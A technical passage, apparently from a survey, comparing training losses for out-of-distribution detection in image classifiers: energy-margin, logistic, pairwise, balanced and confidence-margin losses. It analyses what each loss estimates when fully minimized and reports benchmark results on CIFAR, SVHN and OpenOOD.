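Liu and colleagues tried a single loss term on the difference between the energies of in-distribution and outlier examples. The difference could stabilize while the energies themselves kept changing. The researchers found training steadier and more flexible with two separate terms, one for in-distribution examples and one for outliers.

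The drift occurs because adding a constant to every logit of every input shifts both energies equally, which leaves the single-margin loss unchanged. With m = 10, the loss is zero for an ID energy of −20 and an outlier energy of −10, and also for −120 and −110. Two fixed margins remove most of this freedom, but each hinge penalizes energies on only one side of its margin, so an ID image has no penalty at −23 or at −500.

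*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) identifies this lack of a limit as a cause of extreme scores in networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Detectors for these networks often combine the energies of neighboring nodes, so one extreme value can affect several scores. The paper adds one loss that bounds the energies and another that reduces shifts in the logits.

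### The 2020 results

Liu and colleagues used the same fine-tuning schedule as Outlier Exposure, also took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, and chose the margins on the same artificial validation outliers. The table gives averages over six test sets, and FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted. Outlier Exposure uses MSP as its score, and the energy-margin loss uses energy.

| ID dataset | FPR95, Outlier Exposure | FPR95, energy margin | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, energy margin |
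|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.03% | 2.45% | 99.19% | 99.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 3.32% | 98.30% | 98.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.10% | 47.55% | 85.19% | 88.46% |

The energy-margin loss performed best on every dataset, and classification error on the two CIFAR datasets stayed within about half a percentage point of the original network's. But more than half of the average gain on CIFAR-100 came from SVHN, where FPR95 fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. It fell by only 4 to 7 points on each of the other five test sets. Each result also comes from a single training run, since only the sample of test images changed between the ten repetitions used for the averages.

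Later reruns differ in the size of the advantage, and even in its direction. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023) used a different network and harder test sets in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 14.8% with the energy-margin loss and 18.2% with Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 43.0% and 51.7%.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the outlier collection, which its creators had withdrawn over offensive content, with 300,000 images from a cleaned subset. The energy-margin loss was barely better on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 5.9% against 6.2%, and worse on CIFAR-100, with 48.9% against 42.1%. It was much better on ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet with tiny images, with 31.3% against 39.7%. The study did not reproduce the large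 gain on SVHN for the CIFAR-100 classifier. Tamang and colleagues describe FPR95 as the share of ID images wrongly flagged, so these figures can't be compared with those from 2020, but the two methods rank the same way by AUROC on all three datasets.

### Choosing the margins and the weight

The margins are absolute energies, so suitable values depend on the scale of a network's logits. Liu and colleagues suggest searching for margins near the network's average energies for ID images and outliers before fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues used margins of −12 and −6 for a system that labels every pixel of a street scene, a gap of 6 compared with 18 and 22 for the CIFAR classifiers.

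The margins also interact with λ, because the penalty is quadratic. Suppose the photograph and house number with energies of −11.19 and −7.11 were training examples for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The photograph's penalty would be 139.5 and the house number's 4.5. Even with λ = 0.1, the photograph's penalty would add 13.9 to the loss, while its classification loss would be near zero. At the start of fine-tuning, a low m_in can therefore make the loss mostly a penalty for small logits on ID images.

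This may be why m_in needs more care than m_out. Liu and colleagues found that results varied little across the m_out values they tried, but too low an m_in made optimization difficult and worsened detection. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) uses the same kind of loss to help choose which unlabeled images people should label. It reports stable results for margins near the average energies, on both CIFAR-100 and a set of three-dimensional shapes. However, its sweep measured the final classifier's accuracy, which could stay level while detection changed.

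*Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a network can satisfy demanding energy margins and still minimize its classification loss, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore do both, but a network can also satisfy the margins and classify badly. For example, the logits (0, 23, 0) satisfy m_in = −23 for an image of class 1 but assign it to class 2. Real networks also share weights between inputs, so they can't shift each input's logits freely.

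*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh et al., 2022) replaces the fixed weight λ with explicit limits. It minimizes a loss for accepting outliers while keeping the loss for rejecting ID inputs to at most α and the classification loss to at most τ. Training uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns each limit into a penalty and increases the penalty's weight whenever the network exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance. An engineer then chooses how much ID performance to give up, which is easier to reason about than λ.

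On CIFAR-100, the method's FPR95 was 7.4 percentage points lower than Outlier Exposure's. This improvement can't be attributed entirely to the limits, because the method also trained on different data, an unlabeled mixture of ID and OOD inputs like those a deployed classifier would receive.

### Logistic losses without margins

Several successors replace the hinges with a logistic loss, which needs no margins. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, pass the energy through a small network φ and treat the result as the logit of a binary classifier:

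P(ID) = σ(−φ(E))

ID input: −log σ(−φ(E))

outlier: −log σ(φ(E))

If φ(E) = E, this is the energy part of the reject-class loss with the reject logit fixed at 0. Learning φ lets the boundary move to where the energies lie, and the output is a probability instead of an unbounded score.

The loss has a weight relative to the main task, and someone has to choose the size of φ, although Du and colleagues call the loss free of hyperparameters. φ need not be an increasing function, so it could in principle assign a high probability of being OOD to inputs with unusually low energy, which a threshold on energy alone cannot do.

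The ablation compares three losses on the same outliers, which the method generates by sampling unlikely feature vectors around each class. The task is object detection, which means finding and labeling the objects in a photograph. The known classes came from either PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, or BDD-100k, a set of driving scenes. The test outliers were objects from another photograph collection. The last two columns give mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the system finds and labels known objects.

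| Loss | FPR95, PASCAL-VOC | FPR95, BDD-100k | mAP, PASCAL-VOC | mAP, BDD-100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared hinges | 49.8% | 54.3% | 46.5 | 29.5 |
| Reject class | 65.3% | 53.0% | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| Logistic | 47.5% | 44.3% | 48.9 | 31.3 |

The logistic loss did best throughout, though its lead over the hinges on PASCAL-VOC is smaller than its standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs. The full method also learns a weight for each class inside the energy. With these weights fixed at 1, FPR95 rose to 51.6% on PASCAL-VOC and 49.3% on BDD-100k, so the change from hinge to logistic doesn't account for the whole result.

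The logistic form is still in use. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses the VOS loss but generates the outliers differently. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), on three-dimensional laser scans, criticizes the need to tune margins and temperature separately for each task. It adds a set of negative logits to the energy score, similar to a classifier's having several reject outputs, and trains the resulting "relative energy" as a binary classification problem.

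### Training on energy differences

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to fixed margins on theoretical grounds. In the density formula −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z, the term log Z is constant for a finished network but changes during training. Lowering an ID image's energy therefore doesn't necessarily raise its probability density. They plotted an estimate of Z during fine-tuning and found that it fluctuated widely. Their replacement compares one ID image with one outlier:

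L_pair = −log σ((E(x_out) − E(x_in)) / β)

where β sets how large a difference the loss asks for. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign.) The log Z terms cancel in the subtraction.

The cancellation is correct, but it doesn't show that fixed margins harm detection. At any point in training, Z is the same for every input, so it can't affect how the energies rank them, and a hinge loss doesn't have to maximize a likelihood to produce a useful ranking. The new loss also has the same problem as the single-margin hinge, because adding a constant to every logit leaves it unchanged.

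Wu and colleagues compared the hinges with the pairwise loss, using altered ID images as training outliers, such as images that were rotated, blurred or had their patches rearranged. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was nearly equal, at 15.6% for the hinges and 15.3% for the pairwise loss. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 49.8% and 39.3%. The largest improvement there was on SVHN, where FPR95 fell from 36.2% to 8.0%. When the test outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, which resemble the known classes most closely, FPR95 rose from 63.4% with the hinges to 69.9% with the pairwise loss.

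### A different margin for each outlier

The original loss gives every outlier the same margin. Choi and colleagues observed that a trained classifier doesn't spread auxiliary outliers evenly over its classes, and proposed regularizing an outlier more strongly when it resembles a class that attracts many outliers.

Their method first runs the trained classifier on the outliers and records the share π_j that it assigns to each class j. It then computes, for each outlier,

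Z_γ = p_1 w_1 + … + p_K w_K, where w_j = π_j^γ / (π_1^γ + … + π_K^γ)

This Z_γ has nothing to do with the normalizing constant Z above. It is large when the outlier looks like a class that attracts many others, and γ controls how much the differences between classes matter. The outlier term becomes

Z_γ · max(0, m_out + α Z_γ − E)²

so a larger Z_γ raises both the margin and the weight. The paper prints the difference inside the hinge the other way round, which would penalize outliers for having high energy.

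Suppose the classifier assigns 60%, 30% and 10% of the outliers to three classes, with γ = 1, α = 10 and m_out = −5. Outliers with logits (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4) have the same energy, which is high enough that the original loss would penalize neither. The first outlier resembles the first class, so its Z_γ is 0.58, its margin rises to 0.77 and its penalty rises to 13.5. The second resembles the third class, so its Z_γ is 0.12, its margin is −3.82 and its penalty is 0.007.

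| ID dataset | FPR95, energy margin | FPR95, balanced | AUROC, energy margin | AUROC, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 33.8% | 30.6% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 64.5% | 61.2% | 76.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.8% | 14.5% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.0% | 42.9% | 85.8% | 85.9% |

The balanced loss clearly helped on the two long-tailed datasets but barely helped on the balanced ones. Most of the improvement came from the weight. On CIFAR-10-LT, FPR95 was 31.0% with only the weight adjusted and 32.4% with only the margin adjusted. Reversing the scheme, so that outliers resembling the less popular classes received more regularization, raised FPR95 to 39.8%. This supports Choi and colleagues' explanation, but they appear to have picked γ from a sweep over the same test sets, which could explain the small gains on the balanced datasets.

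*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same imbalance by changing the scale of the energy. For each class, the method divides an image's exp(z_k) by the sum of exp(z_k) over the ID images and outliers in the training batch. A common class with generally high logits and a rare class with low ones then contribute on the same scale. Because the normalized values have a fixed range, the loss no longer needs margins tuned to each dataset.

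### A margin on confidence

Tamang and colleagues apply the idea of a margin to MSP instead of energy. They keep the uniform-target loss and add a term that compares every ID image in a batch with every outlier. For N of each, the added term is

max(0, m − D), where D = (1/N) · sum over all pairs of max(0, MSP_in − MSP_out)²

The term is positive until the classifier is sufficiently more confident on the ID images than on the outliers. It acts on MSP, which is also the score the detector uses.

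The formula has two problems as printed. It is meant to correct outliers that are more confident than ID images, but such pairs contribute zero to D and have no gradient, so training can use this term only to widen gaps that are already in the right direction. The sum also runs over N² pairs but is divided by N, so D is N times the average squared gap. With the paper's batch size of N = 128, a gap of 0.1 in every pair gives D = 1.28, which exceeds every margin tested. Unless the code averages over pairs, the added term would stop affecting training long before the confidences were well separated.

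With m fixed at 0.5, FPR95 was 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and 41.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.2% and 42.1% for the uniform-target loss alone. Choosing the best m for each dataset and network lowered the CIFAR-100 figure to 37.5%. But the best values, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, came from results on the test outliers, so the fixed margin gives the fairer estimate of what the extra term adds.

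## What each loss estimates when it is fully minimized

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a network trained with each loss would output if it had unlimited data and could represent any function. Under those conditions, the uniform-target, reject-class and energy-margin losses, though they look quite different, all estimate combinations of the same two quantities.

We write p(i|x) for the probability that input x is in-distribution (ID), where i stands for in-distribution and o for the outliers used in training. We write c_k for p(k|x, i), the probability that x belongs to class k if it is ID. A photograph might have p(i|x) = 0.9 yet be equally likely to show a cat or a dog, so that its largest c_k is 0.5.

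### What p(i|x) depends on

Let p(x|i) be the density of x among ID data, meaning how common inputs like x are there, and p(x|o) its density among the training outliers. Bayes' rule gives

p(i|x) = p(x|i) / (p(x|i) + λ · p(x|o))

where λ = p(o)/p(i) is the ratio of outliers to ID inputs in the training mix. If x is nine times as common among ID data as among outliers, p(i|x) is 0.90 for an equal mix and 0.82 when there are twice as many outliers.

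For the uniform-target loss, the weight on the outlier term acts as λ, the ratio of outliers to ID inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues used a weight of 0.5, which is equivalent to a mix in which one input in three is an outlier. For a reject class trained without a weight, the ratio comes from the training data, so λ is 2 if the loss averages over a pool of 50,000 ID images and 100,000 outliers.

Changing λ changes the value of p(i|x) but not how it ranks inputs, because p(i|x) always rises with the ratio of the two densities. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this ratio is the best possible score for separating two distributions. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score accepts fewer outliers while accepting the same share of ID inputs. The result doesn't involve class labels, but it holds only if the test outliers come from the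 same distribution as the training outliers.

### A separate output and a reject class

A network that can represent any function can choose its output for each input independently. Minimizing the whole loss then reduces to minimizing the expected loss at each x:

p(i|x) · (expected ID loss at x) + (1 − p(i|x)) · (outlier loss at x)

The simplest case is the separate ID-versus-outlier output. If q is its predicted probability that x is ID, the expected loss is

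−p(i|x) · log q − (1 − p(i|x)) · log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = p(i|x). For an input with p(i|x) = 0.9, predicting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.33, while predicting 0.99 gives 0.47. The other K outputs learn only from ID inputs, so their softmax probabilities become the class probabilities c_k.

The same principle applies to any number of outputs. When an input can have different labels, the cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies of those labels. With a reject class, an input has label k with probability p(i|x) · c_k and label K+1 with probability 1 − p(i|x). The fully trained network outputs exactly these probabilities, so the two scores introduced earlier become

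s_1 = 1 − p_{K+1} = p(i|x)

s_2 = largest p_k among the known classes = p(i|x) · c_max

where c_max is the largest c_k. The score s_2 is the probability that the predicted class is correct, with every outlier counted as an error.

The reject class therefore solves the detection problem through s_1, but it doesn't determine the energy E by itself. With r as the reject logit, the probability of not rejecting is σ(−E − r), so the ideal network satisfies

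−E − r = log(p(i|x) / (1 − p(i|x)))

Minimizing the loss fixes only the sum of E and r. A network could therefore give two equally familiar inputs different energies, as long as their reject logits differ by the opposite amount. This makes energy an unreliable score unless r is constant.

The logistic energy loss of VOS and *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* has no separate reject logit. When the loss is fully minimized, the output σ(−φ(E)) equals p(i|x). Both methods train on synthetic outliers, so this is the probability that x is ID rather than a synthetic outlier.

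### Uniform targets mix the two quantities

With the uniform-target loss, the ID inputs at x have label k with probability c_k, and each outlier has a target of 1/K for every class. The average target for class k is therefore

p_k = p(i|x) · c_k + (1 − p(i|x)) / K

Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, training on this average has the same expected loss as training on the separate targets. The network's ideal prediction is the average itself, a mixture of the class probabilities and the uniform distribution. Its MSP is

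s_3 = p(i|x) · c_max + (1 − p(i|x)) / K = p(i|x) · (c_max − 1/K) + 1/K

An input with p(i|x) = 1 keeps its ordinary class probabilities, and one with p(i|x) = 0 gets a uniform prediction. For values in between, the loss multiplies the difference between any two class probabilities by p(i|x). When the loss is fully minimized, the prediction for an outlier that resembles a class therefore loses all trace of that resemblance only if the input never occurs in the ID data.

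A reject-class network can reproduce this score by dividing the reject probability equally among the known classes and taking the largest total, which gives s_3 = s_2 + (1 − s_1)/K. The reverse is not generally possible. With three classes, a prediction of (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) could come from an input that is certainly ID with those class probabilities, or from one that has p(i|x) = 0.25 and would certainly belong to class 1 if it were ID.

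This ambiguity gives some support to the objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a classifier trained with uniform targets is still misspecified, because it can choose only among the ID classes. The K probabilities combine two kinds of uncertainty and cannot always separate them.

They still contain more information about p(i|x) than MSP does. Every class receives at least (1 − p(i|x))/K from the uniform part of the mixture, which means that

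p(i|x) ≥ 1 − K · (smallest p_k)

A prediction of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) implies that p(i|x) is at least 0.97, whereas (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) implies only that it is at least 0.25. If at least one class has zero probability for the input under the ID distribution, this lower bound equals p(i|x). This may help explain why Hendrycks and colleagues got better detection after replacing MSP with the cross-entropy to uniform, which is sensitive to very small probabilities.

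### Energy margins separate them

An ideal network can minimize the two parts of the energy-margin loss independently, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities. The classification loss sets the probabilities to c_k, as in an ordinary classifier, and the energy penalties set the overall level of the logits.

Between the two margins, the expected energy penalty at x is proportional to

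p(i|x) · (E − m_in)² + (1 − p(i|x)) · (m_out − E)²

Its derivative is zero when

E = p(i|x) · m_in + (1 − p(i|x)) · m_out

This is an average of the margins, weighted by how likely the input is to be ID or an outlier. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, the optimal energy is −21.2 for an input with p(i|x) = 0.9 and −14 for one with 0.5. The optimal energy for an input that occurs in both distributions lies between the margins, because moving an energy outside them back toward them reduces the expected penalty.

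The negative energy rises in a straight line with p(i|x), so it ranks inputs exactly as s_1 does. The margins affect only the scale. An engineer could even recover the probability from an ideal network with the formula

p(i|x) = (m_out − E) / (m_out − m_in)

Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the weight λ here sets the importance of the energy penalties relative to classification, not the proportion of outliers. It multiplies both penalties, so it cancels when they are balanced against each other. The original loss averages over ID inputs and outliers separately and adds the averages with equal weight, so its p(i|x) refers to an equal mix of the two.

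In the ideal case, energy-margin training leaves MSP at c_max. If MSP detects outliers better after this training in practice, the gain must come from changes to the features that the two parts of the loss share.

The pairwise energy loss of Wu and colleagues is minimized when the energy equals −β · log(p(x|i)/p(x|o)) plus an arbitrary constant, which again gives the ranking of s_1.

### The length term in the objectosphere loss

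The analysis by Bitterwolf's group doesn't cover the objectosphere loss, but the same method works for its length penalty. Let L be the length of the feature vector. For L between 0 and ξ, the expected penalty is proportional to

p(i|x) · (ξ − L)² + (1 − p(i|x)) · L²

and its derivative is zero at

L = ξ · p(i|x)

Taken alone, the length term would therefore make feature length another estimate of p(i|x), on a scale from 0 to ξ. With ξ = 10, an input with p(i|x) = 0.9 would have a feature vector of length 9. The weight λ on the penalty cancels here too.

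The full loss also includes the uniform-target loss, and the two parts can conflict because the feature vector determines the logits. The second theorem of Dhamija and colleagues shows that there is no conflict for an input that only occurs among outliers if the final layer has no bias terms. But an ID input that is equally likely to belong to any of ten classes should ideally have a uniform prediction and a feature vector of length at least ξ. A network with many features can satisfy both, but one with only two features normally has to compromise.

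If both parts did reach their minimum, multiplying MSP by feature length would give ξ · p(i|x) · s_3. This product depends more on p(i|x) than MSP alone does, which may be one reason the scaled score did well on photographs.

### How the scores rank the same inputs

An input counts as familiar under every score when p(i|x) and c_max are both high, but the scores can differ when only one is high. Suppose a ten-class classifier receives three inputs. Input A is probably ID but evenly split between two classes. Input B is slightly more likely to be an outlier than ID, but if it is ID, its class is almost certain. Input C is the same as B except that p(i|x) is 0.50. The table uses energy margins of −23 and −5 and only the length term, with ξ = 10.

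| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being ID | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Largest class probability if ID | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| s_1 | 0.900 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| s_2 | 0.450 | 0.437 | 0.475 |
| s_3 | 0.460 | 0.491 | 0.525 |
| Energy | −21.2 | −13.3 | −14.0 |
| Feature length | 9.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The two reject-class scores, s_1 and s_2, both rank A as more familiar than B, but the uniform-target score, s_3, ranks B as more familiar than A. The two methods would therefore order these inputs differently even if both classifiers were perfectly trained. The reject-class scores also differ from each other on A and C, since s_1 ranks A higher and s_2 ranks C higher.

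A and B swap order between s_2 and s_3 because s_3 = s_2 + (1 − s_1)/K, and the extra term is larger for inputs that are more likely to be outliers. It adds 0.010 to A's score and 0.054 to B's, a difference that exceeds B's deficit of 0.013 under s_2. The extra term is at most 1/K, so it matters less when there are many classes. With 100 classes and the same two probabilities, s_3 would be 0.451 for A and 0.442 for B, the same order as under s_2.

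Changing the test-time score can also remove the reversal. Suppose B's remaining class probability of 0.05 belongs to a single other class. Under uniform targets, A's ideal prediction then has two probabilities of 0.46 and eight of 0.01, while B's has one of 0.491, one of 0.077 and eight of 0.054. The cross-entropy to uniform is 3.84 for A and 2.66 for B, so this score ranks A as more familiar. B scores lower because its eight smallest probabilities are larger than A's, which reflects its higher chance of being an outlier.

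The training weight λ can also change the rankings under s_2 and s_3, but not under s_1. The scores s_2 and s_3 combine p(i|x) with class probabilities that don't depend on λ, so changing λ shifts the balance between them. If λ falls from 1 to 0.5, p(i|x) rises to 0.947 for A and 0.630 for B. Their s_2 scores become 0.474 and 0.599, so B ranks first. If λ rises to 2 instead, A ranks first under all three scores.

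The best ranking depends on the purpose. For only separating ID inputs from outliers, it is s_1. For a classifier that must also abstain on ID inputs it would probably mislabel, *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best rule uses a weighted sum of the probability of a wrong class and the density ratio p(x|o)/p(x|i), with weights that depend on the penalties for the errors. A reject class, a separate output or an energy-margin loss can supply both quantities. Uniform targets supply both only when p(i|x) can be recovered from the smallest class probability.

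### Ambiguous ID inputs that look like outliers

The score s_3 also fails to distinguish some ID inputs from outliers. If an ID input is equally likely to belong to any of the K classes, c_max is 1/K and the term in brackets is zero. The score is then 1/K whatever the value of p(i|x), which is the same score an obvious outlier gets.

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same in every country. Half of the training photographs show the common side, and the outliers are photographs of poker chips. A perfectly trained classifier with uniform targets would predict the right country for every national side. But it would give a uniform prediction for both the common side and a poker chip. (The paper's appendix assigns the chips a p(i|x) of 1, which is a misprint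 for 0.)

The problem lies in the training loss as well as the score. If each country has the same set of common-side photographs, their labels average to the uniform target, so the loss on one of these photographs is the same as on a poker chip. Training therefore does nothing to make the classifier's predictions for the two differ. Any other score computed from the K probabilities, including the cross-entropy to uniform, fails in the same way.

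A reject class can tell a common-side photograph of a coin from a poker chip. s_1 is close to 1 for the photograph and close to 0 for the chip. With 20 countries, s_2 is 0.05 for the coin and 0 for the chip, so s_2 also separates them. But s_2 still ranks ambiguous coins low. An outlier with p(i|x) = 0.1 and c_max = 0.95 has an s_2 of 0.095, so a threshold low enough to accept the coin would also accept this outlier.

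Narasimhan and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which every input is equally likely to belong to each known class. An ordinary classifier's MSP is then constant, so any threshold either accepts all inputs or rejects them all. Uniform-target training would not help, because a mixture of two uniform distributions is still uniform.

Real ID images that are ambiguous usually resemble two or three classes, not all of them. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) built a dataset of such cases, Ambiguous-MNIST, by generating handwritten digits that fit several labels. According to the paper, confidence and entropy scores don't distinguish this kind of ambiguity from unfamiliarity. With ten classes, an ID digit split evenly between two of them has an s_3 of 0.50. That is well above the 0.10 of an obvious outlier, but no higher than the score of an input with p(i|x) = 0.5 and c_max = 0.9.

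The cross-entropy to uniform works better in the two-way case because the ID digit's other eight probabilities are close to zero. This score fails completely only on inputs that are evenly ambiguous among all K classes. That failure is unlikely to affect a classifier of animals and vehicles much, but it could be serious if many ID inputs lack the detail needed to tell the classes apart, as the common side of the coin does.

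### Finite networks and unfamiliar outliers

These results describe fully minimized losses, but a real network may stop far from that point. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that convergence can be arbitrarily slow and that each method may favor some solutions over others. Two losses with the same ideal ranking can therefore perform differently. When the group trained the losses under matched conditions, even those with different ideal rankings mostly performed alike.

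Narasimhan and colleagues bound the error of a separate ID-versus-outlier output. With an equal mix of ID inputs and outliers, the average error in p(i|x) is at most the square root of half the excess loss, which is the amount by which the logistic loss exceeds its minimum. If the excess is 0.02, the estimate is off by at most 0.10 on average. The bound shows that the estimate improves as training approaches the optimum, but it doesn't provide a usable error bar because nobody knows the minimum loss for real images.

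The ideal analysis also can't show whether uniform targets make predictions too soft, because Wan and colleagues' argument is about single training steps. The path of training can affect how a finite network generalizes even if two methods would end with the same predictions on the training outliers.

A larger limitation is that p(i|x) refers only to the outliers used in training. It compares how common an input is in two distributions, so it provides little information about an input that is very rare in both. If an input cannot occur in either, p(i|x) is undefined and the losses do not constrain the network's output there.

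If the training outliers are uniform noise, p(x|o) is the same for every image, so p(i|x) ranks images by their density among the ID data. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, it separated the two perfectly and had an average AUROC of only 45.9% on seven other kinds of outlier, slightly worse than chance. Separating photographs from noise is easy, and the network did it without learning what distinguishes one kind of photograph from another.

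Outliers from a single narrow source cause a similar problem. The same group trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a separate output, using only house numbers as outliers. The s_1 score had an AUROC of 100% on house numbers but averaged only 58.5% on seven other test sets. Using s_2 from the same network raised that average to 90.2%, because the class probabilities were still informative when p(i|x) was not. With a reject class, the averages were closer, at 83.6% for s_1 and 89.6% for s_2, and s_1 had the better average FPR95. So s_2 is likely, but not guaranteed, to do better on unfamiliar outliers.

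Narasimhan and colleagues found the same dependence on the training outliers when they estimated the density ratio for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Their estimator trained on outliers often performed best when the test outliers came from the same collection as the training outliers. When the test outliers came from a different collection, the estimator often did worse than those that used only ID data, probably because its estimate of the density ratio no longer applied.

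## Detection and in-distribution accuracy under matched training

A fair test of which loss works better in practice uses the same architecture, training schedule and auxiliary outliers for every loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues came close to this with a 40-layer Wide ResNet, taking the known classes from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and the outliers from OpenImages, a large and varied collection of photographs.

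In this comparison, the networks with uniform targets, a reject class or a separate ID-versus-outlier output were trained with outliers from start to finish, on one shared schedule. The energy-margin network was made by fine-tuning the finished plain classifier with outliers for 10 passes over the data.

### The same network with each loss

The tables give accuracy on ID test images and FPR95, the share of outliers accepted. The average covers all test sets except OpenImages, which supplied the training outliers. The score s_1 is the estimated probability that an input is ID, and s_2 is that probability times the largest class probability.

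With CIFAR-10 as the known classes:

| Training and score | Accuracy | Average FPR95 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MSP | 95.16% | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Uniform-target, MSP | 95.06% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 3.5% |
| Reject class, s_1 | 95.21% | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 0.05% |
| Reject class, s_2 | 95.21% | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 1.7% |
| Separate output, s_1 | 95.28% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 77.5% | 0.04% |
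| Separate output, s_2 | 95.28% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 58.8% | 0.6% |
| Energy margin, energy | 94.13% | 18.6% | 10.4% | 65.6% | 1.4% |

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes:

| Training and score | Accuracy | Average FPR95 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MSP | 77.16% | 67.6% | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| Uniform-target, MSP | 77.19% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 84.6% | 1.3% |
| Reject class, s_1 | 77.61% | 31.1% | 11.6% | 93.9% | 0.07% |
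| Reject class, s_2 | 77.61% | 33.3% | 37.1% | 84.5% | 1.3% |
| Separate output, s_1 | 77.35% | 31.9% | 10.8% | 95.3% | 0.08% |
| Separate output, s_2 | 77.35% | 33.0% | 37.3% | 82.7% | 1.8% |
| Energy margin, energy | 73.47% | 35.9% | 39.5% | 92.8% | 1.4% |

Training on outliers mattered far more than the choice of loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues also averaged their results over five combinations of known classes and outliers, but left out the energy margin. The plain classifier accepted 60.8% of outliers. The uniform-target, reject-class and separate-output detectors each accepted between 18.4% and 19.6%, and none of the three was best in all five combinations.

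The averages depend heavily on the choice of test sets. These outlier-trained networks accepted almost none of the classroom photographs or the two kinds of noise, so the order of the methods depends on SVHN and a few harder sets. On CIFAR-100, for example, the reject class looks better with s_1 than with s_2, but without SVHN its average FPR95 would be 35.0% with s_1 and 32.6% with s_2.

In-distribution accuracy hardly changed for the networks trained with outliers throughout, but the energy-margin network lost 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on CIFAR-100. The paper's text says that every method with outliers was more accurate than the plain classifier, which its figures contradict. Fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned for 10 epochs and their error rates stayed within about half a point of the original network's. The two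 studies used different outliers and data augmentation, so the cause remains unclear.

### Familiar-looking outliers

With the s_1 score, the reject-class network for CIFAR-10 accepted 0.05% of new OpenImages photographs but 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images. The plain classifier, which was trained without outliers, accepted 60.4% of the CIFAR-100 images. Outlier training can therefore make a detector almost perfect on outliers like those it was trained on, but worse on near-OOD images.

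The likely reason is that OpenImages photographs differ from CIFAR images in style as well as subject. Both CIFAR datasets are labeled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images and share its tiny, tightly framed style. A network can learn to treat that style as a sign that an image is ID. Results on other images from 80 Million Tiny Images support this explanation. The reject-class network accepted 56.4% of them with s_1, slightly more than the plain classifier's 53.4%.

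Switching to s_2 lowered the share of accepted CIFAR-100 images from 72.0% to 55.2%, but raised the share of accepted SVHN images from 2.4% to 7.5%. No loss or score helped the CIFAR-100 classifier reject CIFAR-10 images, and every network trained on outliers accepted more of them than the plain classifier did.

### Results on OpenOOD v1.5

Wan and colleagues tested AOE, their adaptive version of the uniform-target loss, on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark with a ResNet-18. They trained two classifiers on CIFAR datasets, using small photographs from 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. They trained a third on 200 ImageNet classes, using the other 800 classes in the standard set as outliers.

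Two of the methods tested, LogitNorm and T2FNorm, use no outliers. During training, LogitNorm fixes the length of the logit vector, and T2FNorm fixes the length of the feature vector. Each cell below gives near-OOD FPR95, far-OOD FPR95 and ID accuracy, in that order.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MSP | 48.2 / 31.7 / 95.1% | 54.8 / 58.7 / 77.3% | 54.8 / 35.4 / 86.4% |
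| LogitNorm | 29.3 / 13.8 / 94.3% | 62.9 / 53.6 / 76.3% | 57.8 / 25.3 / 86.2% |
| T2FNorm | 26.5 / 12.8 / 94.7% | 58.5 / 51.3 / 76.4% | 55.7 / 25.3 / 86.5% |
| Uniform-target | 19.8 / 13.1 / 94.6% | 30.7 / 54.8 / 76.8% | 52.6 / 35.2 / 85.8% |
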